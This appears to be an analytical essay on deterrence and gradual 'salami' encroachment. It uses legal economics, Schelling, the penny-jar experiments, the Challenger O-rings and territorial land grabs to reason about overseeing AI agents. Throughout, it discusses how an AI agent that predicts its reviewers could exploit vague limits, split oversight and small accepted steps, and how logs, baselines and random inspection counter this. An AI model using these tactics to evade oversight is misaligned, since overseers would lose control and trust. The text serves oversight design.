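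Vagueness deters a cautious agent more than one with little to lose, and it barely deters one that can already predict the response. In the example, an agent that knows nothing about the threshold does best to stop at (100 − penalty)/2, which is 20 if it counts the penalty as 60 units and 50 if it doesn't care about the penalty. A clear, low threshold that overseers enforce works against all three kinds of agent, so the case for clarity gets stronger as agents get better at prediction.

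An AI also usually has more than one overseer, and a group needs a procedure for deciding when to respond. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition whose response follows entirely from rules it has fixed in advance, so only its adversary makes a strategic choice. In the model, a coalition that can impose a larger penalty deters attacks in a wider range of circumstances. The coalition must then work out which decision rule deters best. An agent facing such a group would have to predict the outcome of a procedure, which could be easier than predicting people if the procedure is public.

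### What the economics of law adds

Legal scholars have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. When learning what a rule requires costs less than predicting how a court will apply a standard, people are more likely to act as the rule requires.

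A rule takes effort to write once, but a standard has to be interpreted every time it applies. This favours rules for AI agents, which may take thousands of similar actions in a day. But an agent that predicts its reviewers well can interpret a standard with little effort, so if it means to comply, it can follow a vague instruction almost as easily as a precise one. If it doesn't mean to comply, the vagueness no longer deters it.

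Kaplow also distinguished when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A short rule will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, but a longer rule can fix many of these errors and still tell people in advance what it requires. So gaps in a rule are not, by themselves, a reason to prefer a standard.

It might seem that uncertainty about a legal limit always makes people more careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it can also make them less so. They considered someone who chooses a level of activity, x, that benefits him and harms others, such as a railway that can run more trains but will set more fields alight with its sparks. He must choose before he knows where a court will set the limit. If the court finds that he exceeded it, he pays for all the harm. At the level of x that is best for society as a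 whole, his incentive to go slightly further is

(1 − F)L′ − F′L.

L is the harm at that level, and F is the chance that he will have to pay for it. L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of paying rise as he goes further. The first part of the expression is positive because he may escape payment, and that possibility tempts him to do too much. The second part has the opposite effect, because a little more restraint improves his chance of paying nothing. He will be too bold if the total is positive and too careful if it is negative.

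Slight vagueness about a limit can encourage caution, but extreme vagueness undermines it. Suppose the best level of an activity is 50, harm grows with the square of the level, and the court is equally likely to set the limit anywhere within a band centred on 50. If the band is narrower than 25 to 75, the person subject to the limit will be too careful, because a small retreat makes him much less likely to exceed it. If the band is wider, he will be too bold.

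The size of the payment also matters. If someone pays only for the harm above what the limit would have allowed, uncertainty never makes him too careful, and he does too much whenever he might escape payment. An overseer who only reverses an agent's latest overstep creates the same incentive.

Economists had often recommended multiplying the penalty to make up for a low chance of punishment. If half of all offenders escape, for example, the penalty should double. Calfee and Craswell found that this multiplier is right when offenders pay only for the excess harm. When they pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is smaller, and sometimes below one. Heavy penalties for crossing a vague line can therefore do harm by making an AI agent so careful that it refuses useful work nobody would have objected to.

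### Random enforcement

A defender can also make its response unpredictable on purpose. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling proposed that a defender who cannot get reliable trip-wires might benefit from "an occasional booby trap placed at random". If a commitment's details are too ambiguous for the defender to honour it every time, a reputation for sometimes being unreasonable may discourage people from looking for loopholes.

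Rare booby traps may achieve little against a well-informed agent. Suppose the agent that expects a threshold between 55 and 65 also sees a one-in-ten chance that the overseers will respond earlier, with every point below 55 equally likely. It still goes to 55, and the overseers would have to raise the penalty from 20 to more than 440 to make it stop sooner. More frequent traps work better. With the penalty at 20, the agent stops before 55 once the chance of an early response is above about 42 per cent.

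Schelling worked out how often a defender must carry out a random threat. If an intruder gains 1 by defying the threat when nothing happens, and loses X when the defender carries it out, the defender must do so with a probability greater than

1/(1 + X).

If the intruder stands to lose 4, for instance, the defender has to respond more than 20 per cent of the time. Going far above this minimum is risky because the threat may fail if the intruder misunderstood it or could no longer stop, and the defender then suffers from carrying it out.

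Uncertainty helps a defender when it concerns how events will unfold rather than his own motives. A defender who says that he may respond has admitted that he may not, and the intruder will assume that he will do whatever he prefers when the time comes. Schelling argued that a threat that "leaves something to chance" is believable only when the result is partly outside the defender's control. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where two people roped together may slip although neither wants to fall.

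The distinction matters for AI because a good model of a tired reviewer's motives and habits helps predict whether they will report a minor breach, but no knowledge of the reviewer helps predict which logs a fair draw will select for them to read. Schelling thought that countries might use sampling in a similar way to monitor arms-control agreements, with each side learning enough to confirm that the other was complying, but not enough to plan a surprise attack.

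Overseers can therefore publish the line, the penalty and the odds of an inspection, and keep secret only which actions they will inspect. Well-behaved agents would then know what is allowed, without badly behaved ones learning which crossings would escape inspection. This wouldn't help if inspectors failed to recognise a crossing, or found one and let it pass.

### False alarms and assurances

Unpredictable responses also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. Schelling considered a watchdog whose chance of biting innocent visitors rises with its chance of biting trespassers. Each mistaken bite is also bad for the owner, which limits how fierce a dog is worth keeping.

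In his calculation, these false alarms did not change the minimum probability of punishment needed to deter crossings. But the minimum rises if the intruder takes into account the penalties it would suffer while behaving well. Suppose again that it loses 4 when punished. Without false alarms, the overseers must punish more than 20 per cent of crossings. If they punish good conduct half as often as crossings, they must punish more than 33 per cent of crossings, and if three-quarters as often, more than 50 per cent. If they punish both equally often, the intruder has no reason to comply, however often they punish.

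The same problem arises when a threat comes without a believable assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that "one more step and I shoot" can deter only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. Otherwise he has no reason to stop. This is why libraries that want their books back and tax authorities that want unpaid taxes offer forgiveness. Schelling sometimes used the vague threat of his anger on his children, until one of them pointed out that he was already angry. The mistake can be much worse between states, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to attack first.

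If an agent cared about avoiding shutdown or retraining but expected its overseers to do one or the other however it behaved, it would likewise have little to lose by crossing a line. Overseers cannot promise never to replace an agent, but they can promise that staying within its limits will not count against it, and this promise becomes easier to believe the longer they keep it. They can enforce limits at random without breaking the promise, provided they randomize only which actions they inspect and restrict the agent only when an inspection finds that it crossed a line.

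## How people and organisations judge gradual change

A random inspection achieves little if the inspector looks at a breach of a red line and sees nothing wrong. People often judge an action by comparing it with what came just before, so they might accept a series of small steps but reject a single jump to the same point. The best-known experiment on this has not held up well. The strongest historical case suggests that people can notice every step and still accept each one for a stated reason.

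### The penny-jar experiments

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed participants photographs of a jar of pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the money inside. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups judged identical figures from that round to the sixteenth.

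In the first study, approvers earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. A computer checked one approval in ten and deducted $5 if the estimate was too inaccurate. Approving a $14 estimate that the approver knew was false earned 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted to put approvers in the position of an auditor whose client pays the fees. Later studies changed the payments. The table gives the share of inflated estimates that participants approved.

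| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each estimate they approved | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | A share of each estimate they approved | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | A share of each estimate they approved | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

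The gap in the first study was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In the third study, money and gradualness each raised the average number of approvals by about 1.3 out of six.

It is less clear whether the participants failed to notice the rise or noticed and went along with it. In the second study they made their own estimates after twelve rounds and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23, so the slow rise had shifted their perception by about a dollar, but their average guess was still far below the $14 that many of them had just approved. In the third study the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments with words like "fraud", which Gino and Bazerman took as a sign that they had partly failed to notice the ethical problem.

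The round-by-round figures suggest the opposite. In the first study, 26 per cent of the gradual group approved the eleventh estimate, the last one to rise, and 61 per cent approved the twelfth, when the figure had levelled off. People seem to have objected while the estimates were rising and given in once they stopped. The other group also gave in, but more slowly. Its approval rose from 3 per cent straight after the jump to 37 per cent five rounds later.

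### A failed replication

Bazerman, one of the two researchers, has since disowned the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected their data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". By his account, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the published results.

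*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) introduced evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-authored. Harvard Business School's own investigation found that she had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in them, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025). She denies this. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). The penny-jar paper is not one of the four, and a failed replication does not show that anyone invented data. The *Nameless+harmless=blameless* entry in FORRT's replication atlas also records a failed 2025 attempt to replicate a different study by Gino, Bazerman and a third author.

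A single failed replication would not normally count for much. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only about half of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018 replicated. But in this case the original data are missing, and a co-author with every reason to defend the result no longer does. The published statistics also contain an error. One test uses 200 judgements, but the study had only 148, two from each of 74 people, although the difference is still large after correction. The experiments express the hypothesis clearly but currently provide almost no evidence for it.

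Other research concerns the person who misbehaves rather than the observer. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh and colleagues, argues that small transgressions lead to larger ones through moral disengagement, the habit of finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), a paper on repeated opportunities to be dishonest, summarises earlier research suggesting that gradual change encourages this habit and that a focus on avoiding mistakes may hinder it. Overseers could fall into the same habit, because anyone who has approved several steps is partly responsible for the result and would have to admit a mistake to object to the next step.

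### The Challenger O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault that engineers had known about for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation accept one departure from what they originally expected, then another, until such departures count as normal.

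The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would not damage the rings at all. On the second flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded one ring by about a fifth of its thickness. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, blamed holes in the protective putty and changed how technicians applied it.

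In early 1984, gas damaged the sealing rings in two booster joints on one space shuttle flight. Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated the deepest erosion that could occur, cut slightly more than that out of a test ring, and found that the ring still sealed at about three times the normal pressure. Erosion within that margin became acceptable. A year later, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot between the first and second rings of a joint, which meant that gas had got past the first. Thiokol reported that cold made this more likely, but again judged the risk acceptable because such cold was rare in Florida and the joint still had its second ring.

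In April 1985 the first ring in one joint failed and gas eroded the second. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan found a repeating sequence in which engineers formally acknowledged a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence for the next review. The standard shifted from no damage, to damage within a tested margin, to reliance on the backup. The physical damage did not increase steadily over the same period, since the erosion of 1981 remained the deepest in any joint of its type.

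On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly with the rings colder than 53°F. Even this limit came from precedent, as it was the temperature of the coldest flight that had returned safely. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan denied that the managers had knowingly gambled with lives. In her reading, they mostly followed the rules, and the warnings looked weak or ambiguous at the time. This is one interpretation of one case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept anomalies in complicated machines all the time, and they are often right to. Some people at Thiokol were also never reassured. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, warned his managers in writing six months before the accident that the joints could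 cost lives. The case therefore suggests that people can talk themselves into accepting a change they have noticed, and gives little support to the idea that slow change goes unnoticed.

The boiling frog story, which Gino and Bazerman used as a metaphor, is biologically wrong. In the story, a frog in slowly heated water stays there until it dies. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape as the water warmed, while a frog whose brain he had removed did not. Heat harms a frog at much the same temperature however slowly the water warms, so its limit doesn't depend on what it felt a minute earlier.

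### When clear cases become rare

Relative judgement can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of blue and purple dots and asked them to pick out the blue ones. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In a third version, which Big Think describes, participants imagined sitting on a review board for research proposals. When they saw fewer clearly unethical proposals, they judged more of the harmless ones unethical.

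The shift persisted when the researchers warned participants about it, and when they told and paid participants to resist it. Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that awareness of the problem was not enough to prevent it. He thought institutions might need mechanisms to guard against it, but said nobody yet knew what would work.

If reviewers of AI agents behave like this, their response threshold will fall as agents improve. After an agent has caused no serious trouble for months, reviewers might object to things they used to ignore, which would make an intruder's first small steps more likely to draw an objection. The falling threshold would also harm well-behaved agents, because overseers cannot keep a promise that staying within the limits is safe if the limits tighten whenever everyone respects them.

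Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, has found the opposite. People miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. In the dots task, participants didn't have to search and only classified the one item in front of them. This difference could matter for the design of oversight. As breaches get rarer, a reviewer who searches a long log for them may miss a larger share, while a reviewer who classifies flagged actions one at a time may become too strict. Nobody has shown that either effect carries over to reviewing AI agents.

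The penny-jar hypothesis and the dots result are compatible if people judge each item against recent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer's idea of normal moves halfway towards each action they accept, and they object to anything more than 1 unit beyond it. They object immediately if an agent jumps 4 units, but an agent that advances by 0.4 at a time never gets more than 0.8 ahead of their idea of normal, so it can continue indefinitely. If the reviewer's idea of normal moves only a quarter of the way each time, they object at the fourth step. A reviewer who always compares with the starting point objects at the third.

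This also limits how reassuring the dots result is. A clean record makes the reviewer stricter at the start of a campaign, when a response would do the most good, but each step the reviewer accepts reduces that strictness.

### When nobody owns the total

Each of an agent's overseers has different information. A developer may have the agent's tool logs but know little about a customer's business. The customer knows which files matter but not what the agent did for anyone else. An outside evaluator tests one version for a few weeks, and a government may hear only of incidents that someone chose to report. If each of these four overseers objects only after seeing 5 units of encroachment, and each sees a different 4 units, the agent can take 16 units without an objection.

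Sharing information would not be enough, because the bodies also share the benefit of a response. In the earlier campaign of twenty steps, the defender gave up 10 units by responding at the start and avoided losing 18 on average. If the defender were instead four bodies that shared the losses equally, and whichever one responded gave up the full 10 units, that body would avoid only 4.5 units of its own losses. Each would therefore wait for another to act, even with perfect knowledge of the campaign.

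Gino and Bazerman also suggested that approvers in their experiment may have felt that the final decision was not theirs, because one person made the estimate, another approved it and a computer checked a tenth of the approvals. An AI developer divides responsibility in much the same way if one team grants permissions, another reviews logs and a third investigates incidents.

Information also gets lost as it passes up through an organisation. According to the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers had advised against the launch.

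Someone who wants to stop a series of small steps usually has to justify stopping at the latest one. Colleagues have approved the earlier steps, and reopening those approvals means telling them they were wrong. Thiokol's engineers had to explain why the Challenger launch was too dangerous after their company had certified so many others with the same joint. An overseer who asks to withdraw an AI agent's access to a twentieth folder would similarly have to explain why, and citing the previous nineteen would be a weak argument if nobody had the job of counting them.

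### What records and logs can fix

A written baseline solves the problem of reviewers whose idea of normal shifts over time. If overseers record what an agent can access on its first day, anyone can later compare its current access with that record instead of with the previous week's access. Automatic logs allow the same comparison for the agent's conduct, and they don't depend on someone deciding that an action is worth recording. Reviewers can also run statistical tests on the logs to look for slow drift. All of this assumes that the agent can't alter the logs and that reviewers don't rely on the agent's own summaries.

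Separate bodies can also combine what they see if they agree to pool their logs and use the same labels. Customers may refuse for reasons of privacy, and developers for reasons of competition. Software can add up the steps in the pooled logs, but somebody must have the duty to look at the total and the power to act on it.

Even a complete record helps only if people use it to answer the right question. On the night before Challenger's launch, the discussion of temperature centred on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission later added the flights without damage, using figures that NASA and Thiokol already had before the launch. Rings had been damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among those with damage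 would have been less than one in a hundred.

Records help least with deciding whether to accept a step. NASA documented its reviews thoroughly, but each written acceptance became a precedent for the next. Written baselines can also change, as when AI developers revise the thresholds in their own safety policies. A log doesn't make responding easier either, and people still have to judge whether a borderline action is a breach. Judgements of this kind shifted in the dots experiments despite warnings and payment.

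An automatic limit avoids some of this, because it applies the same standard to the hundredth action as to the first. Marshall's launch constraint was meant to work roughly that way, since it required managers to resolve the problem before the next flight. But the same managers could waive it, which took less effort than grounding the shuttle.

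## How often small encroachments succeed between states

No automatic limit protects a state's border, so its government has to judge each encroachment as it happens. Enough encroachments have occurred for political scientists to count the outcomes.

### Counting land grabs

The political scientist Dan Altman sorted the ways states have gained territory since the First World War into three categories. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) illustrates them with an armed criminal who wants a rich man's wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman counts a cession under threat as coercion. He uses the size of the target as a proxy for the aggressor's intentions, so an attempt to conquer a whole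 state counts as brute force and an attempt to take a small part of one counts as a fait accompli.

From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only thirteen publicly declared threats led to a cession. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) quotes these figures from Altman's work and calls them slightly misleading. Both figures count only gains, so the ratio of almost nine to one shows how states got their land but not how often either method works. The count of threats also leaves out those made in private.

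Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945 and almost ended after 1975, but that attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than researchers had recognised. Earlier research held that a norm against conquest had made both kinds rare. Before 1945, an aggressor often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas today it is more likely to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. Aggressors increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman concluded that the danger of war restrains states more than any rule against moving borders does.

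Altman counted 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018, and only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to a war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

His book *Taking Territory* (2026) uses data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. That total includes more than seizures by fait accompli, so it isn't an update of the 112. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, and that the motives often involved image, domestic politics and military officers' ambitions.

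### What the victims did

Victims fight back more often than the figures on islands suggest. In roughly two thirds of land grabs, the victim immediately tried to recover the territory, and most of those attempts succeeded. Victims tended to hold back only if the territory was not vital and they expected restraint to bring a better settlement or help them deal with a more pressing threat. Aggressors had expected an easy conquest and did not want a hard fight, so they tended to give way when they realised that they had underestimated the victim's resolve and overestimated foreign support.

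These findings are compatible with Altman's ratio. If two thirds of victims respond at once, and between half and all of those responses succeed, then between a third and two thirds of seizures last. The odds that a small seizure will last are therefore closer to even than to certain, even though states have gained land this way much more often than by public threats.

An aggressor can keep gaining ground even if only half of its encroachments succeed, as long as each failure loses it only what it was trying to take. It then advances half as fast as it would if every attempt succeeded. But if a failure also starts a war or loses it earlier gains, a 50% success rate is too low to sustain the campaign.

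Reversing an encroachment seems to take action, because demands alone have rarely worked. In ten cases where a government threatened an aggressor to make it restore the previous situation, the threats succeeded only once. The aggressors had usually moved because they thought the other side was unwilling or unable to fight, and threats did little to change their minds. Argentina, for example, kept its troops on the Falklands while a British fleet sailed towards them, and surrendered only after British forces had landed and fought their way to the capital.

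### Florida, 1810 to 1819

These totals do not show how one step leads to another. *Salami Tactics* traces the steps by which the United States took Florida from Spain, which was fighting a civil war at home and losing control of its American empire.

In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to tell the inhabitants of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. In March 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed the agent, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. American forces took Mobile without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with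 more than 1,000 men to fight the Seminole and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders, then argued that Spain had lost its authority over the territory.

None of these steps was enough to make Spain go to war with the United States, because a war would have endangered the rest of its empire. Spain looked for help in Europe, but in October 1818 Britain got the European powers to agree to refuse it military aid. Spain chose not to treat Jackson's invasion as a cause for war, and in 1819 it signed a treaty ceding Florida.

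In return, Spain most wanted a clear and permanent border with the United States further west. It got one, and the United States renounced its claim to Texas. Six years later, the American government told its envoy in newly independent Mexico to ask about moving that border.

Spain was so weak by 1818 that the United States could perhaps have taken Florida in one move. The small steps and denials may have mattered more to audiences other than Spain. Britain's protest led Madison to disavow his agent, and the US Senate narrowly rejected a plan to seize all of Florida during the War of 1812.

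### Georgia and Ukraine, 2008 to 2022

Maass's second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. He published it in 2021, and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following year changes what the case shows.

| Period | Russia's move | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Troops occupy Abkhazia and South Ossetia in a five-day war with Georgia | The United States flies a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sends humanitarian aid | Russia keeps its troops in both regions, and at times moves border fences forward at night |
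| Early 2014 | Soldiers in unmarked uniforms seize Crimea | Ukraine tells its forces there not to resist; the United States and the EU impose sanctions | Russia annexes Crimea |
| 2014 to 2021 | Russia backs separatists in eastern Ukraine | Ukraine fights; the United States commits $2.5 billion in defence aid | The separatists gradually lose ground |
| 2022 | Full-scale invasion | Ukraine fights; Western governments send weapons and widen sanctions, but send no troops to fight | Open war |

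The United States quickly ruled out force in both 2008 and 2014. Its threshold for economic sanctions was lower, and Russia crossed it in Crimea. By the end of 2015, the Russian prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion. Putin probably expected some punishment and went ahead because he valued the naval base at Sevastopol and wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO. He partly improvised the sequence, since the fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president in 2014 appears to have surprised him.

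Ukraine's own response made more difference to the outcome. Its new government didn't fight for Crimea, partly because it feared giving Russia a pretext for a wider intervention, and lost the peninsula within weeks. Ukraine fought in the east, and in January 2022 *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2022) judged that Russia was heading for a slow defeat there. Ukraine's army had improved, Russian cyberattacks had done little on the battlefield, and the country had moved closer to the West. Russia could accept the loss, prolong it, or invade openly, and less than six weeks later it invaded.

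Rákosi kept his early demands modest to prevent his opponents from uniting. Russia's steps were small enough for the United States to tolerate, but they had the opposite effect on Ukraine.

### The South China Sea

China has advanced its claims in the South China Sea mostly with patrols and construction. In *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (2017), Green, Hicks and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined nine incidents in the waters off East Asia that began between 2009 and 2014. They thought China designed its activities to avoid triggering American defence commitments.

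In 2012, Chinese and Philippine ships confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. The Philippine ships eventually left and the Chinese ships stayed. The following year, China began to build artificial islands in the Spratly archipelago, further south. By 2017, according to War on the Rocks, the ports, airfields and sensors on these islands let China's coast guard and maritime militia operate 800 nautical miles or more from the Chinese coast, in waters where Chinese vessels had once been rare. As in Fearon's model, China's gains mattered mainly for what they allowed it to do next.

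The main American red line in the South China Sea is an armed attack on the Philippines, which a treaty between the two countries covers. China mostly uses coast guard ships, which can block another vessel without opening fire. At Second Thomas Shoal, Philippine marines have lived on the Sierra Madre, a dilapidated warship grounded on the reef, since 1999. Chinese vessels began continuous patrols nearby in May 2013, according to AMTI, a maritime research project at CSIS. In a later clash, the Chinese coast guard rammed and boarded Philippine supply boats, injuring people. The Center for Maritime Strategy called the American response "hollow" because it consisted only of statements reaffirming the treaty.

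China has not won every confrontation. In May 2014 it moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, then withdrew it in July, a month ahead of schedule, after a long standoff with Vietnamese ships. Green and colleagues noted that many of China's coercive moves at sea had failed. China has done best where it could build something permanent or stay after the other side had left.

### Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside Soviet-controlled territory, and the Soviet Union never took it. In June 1948 it cut the road, rail and water routes into West Berlin but did not attack the American, British and French garrisons there. The Western powers could have sent an armed convoy, but that might have forced them to fire first. They flew in supplies instead, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot down transport planes. It did not, and lifted the blockade in May 1949. However willing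 the Western powers were to take risks, they needed enough aircraft to feed the city. Schram and Kenkel (2024) count the airlift among the Cold War crises that carried some risk of escalation but depended mainly on what each side could do with conventional forces.

The garrisons were a tripwire. Like the American force in Europe as a whole, they were too small to win, but the Soviet Union could not take the city without attacking them.

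The troops protected only the territory where they were stationed. In July 1961 President Kennedy restated the American commitment to West Berlin, including Western access to the city and the freedom of its people. Less than three weeks later, East Germany closed the border from its own side and began to build the Berlin Wall. The Western powers protested but did not try to remove it.

Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter faits accomplis, and cites West Berlin as the precedent. He also warns that stationing troops can itself provoke the other side. The marines on the Sierra Madre are a tripwire too, but their supplies arrive by sea, and coast guard ships can interfere with deliveries without firing a shot. An aggressor can starve out a garrison by small steps unless the defender has a supply route that only an open attack could close.

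### Korea and Cuba

The other three campaigns mostly stayed below the threshold for a military response by a great power. Schelling describes what happens when aggressors misjudge such thresholds.

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States was fighting within days. The United States in turn misjudged what would bring China into the war. In early October, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would enter if American troops crossed into the North. American leaders discounted the warning and sent troops across, and by November those troops were fighting a large Chinese army. Neither advance was small, so Korea is better evidence that governments badly misread each other than that salami tactics fail.

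Cuba fits the pattern more closely. The Soviet Union had already sent military advisers and air-defence missiles there when Kennedy publicly warned it in September 1962 not to install offensive missiles. But the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had decided to send them months earlier, so the red line came too late to deter him. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, which left the Soviets to choose between turning their ships back and forcing them through. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) used this crisis and the Berlin blockade to test a theory about which red lines are weak.

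The blockades of Berlin and Cuba left opposite sides to decide whether to escalate. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the roads and left the West to decide whether to force them open, until the airlift left the Soviets to decide whether to stop the planes by force. In Cuba, the Soviet Union wanted to present the United States with finished missile sites that it could remove only by attacking. The Americans discovered the sites early enough to impose a blockade instead, which left the Soviets to decide whether to force their ships through.

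### Small steps as a sign that deterrence works

Gannon and his co-authors argued that gray zone conflict, which most writers treat as a failure of deterrence, can also be a partial success, since an aggressor may limit itself to small or deniable moves because it fears the response to a larger one.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If small steps are simply the most efficient way to gain ground, an aggressor will use the same amount of force whether or not its victim has powerful allies. If fear is holding it back, it will use less force against better-protected victims. An article by the same team for E-International Relations compares three countries. Russia used cyberattacks against Estonia, a NATO member, in 2007. It sent regular troops openly into Georgia, where a NATO response was very unlikely. Ukraine was in between, because it had no formal guarantee but bordered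 several NATO members. Russia used force there but disguised it. It held back more in Ukraine than in Georgia even though it had more at stake in Ukraine.

The team also analysed 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018 and found that they were less intense against NATO members. The peer-reviewed version, *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the threat from NATO appeared to restrain Russia "in part".

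NATO members differ from Georgia and Ukraine in more than their membership of the alliance. Pettyjohn and Wasser (2020), in *Competing in Gray Zone*, argued that the success of Russia's gray zone tactics depends largely on how vulnerable the target is, and that they work best in fragile or polarised states. Russia may have done less in some NATO countries partly because it had fewer weaknesses to exploit there.

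Even if the argument is right, it is only about the size of each move. Deterring invasion limits how much an aggressor can take at once, but the aggressor can keep taking smaller steps for years. Russia showed restraint in 2014 and still took Crimea.

If a defender gets better at resisting small steps and nothing else changes, a larger attack becomes relatively more attractive. Gannon and his co-authors feared that this was happening in Ukraine, where Western aid had made the small war not worth fighting for Russia but had not made a large one seem less winnable to it. The invasion fits their account, although Russia had other reasons to invade and one case cannot show which of them mattered. In their model, better defences against small steps can either bring more peace or provoke an escalation to war.

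### What has helped defenders

Some small steps are probably not worth trying to deter. Pettyjohn and Wasser pointed out that Russia's everyday activities, such as propaganda, were already under way, so NATO would have to compel Russia to stop them. They thought NATO could not do this but could still deter more serious aggression.

Green and colleagues similarly concluded from their nine cases that leaders should draw only the red lines they are willing to uphold. They advised the United States to be clearer about which acts it opposes and how it might respond, and to accept more risk. In their view, American leaders had too often tried to eliminate the risk of a confrontation instead of managing it, which assured China that small moves were safe. They also recommended showing restraint and continuing to assure China that its peaceful rise was welcome. The advice is plausible, but all nine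 cases involve the same aggressor, and the United States had not yet tried all of these measures together.

Maass put more weight on preparation. Once a step is complete, the defender has to start the confrontation, so he recommended making the step harder to take. NATO tried to do this in 2016 when it decided to station battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. Maass preferred forces that could slow an invader over ones that would only signal a later response. Maass (2025) applied the same idea to international law, proposing that states define gray zone aggression, criminalise the methods it relies on, and cooperate across borders to identify those responsible.

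Preparation also includes deciding who will respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* notes that the U.S. government has no standing mechanism for a rapid response across its departments, and recommends choosing a lead department before a crisis.

### How far the record applies to AI

These cases are a selective sample. States try to seize territory where they expect to get away with it, so the data omit seizures that defenders deterred. The data also omit steps too minor for anyone to call conquest. Maass chose Florida and Russia because they fit his model closely, so they illustrate it well but are weak tests of it.

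Victims often recovered their territory because the aggressor had misjudged them. An AI agent with a good model of its overseers would make fewer such mistakes, and it would face no pressure from generals or voters. Overseers might therefore reverse their losses less often than states have.

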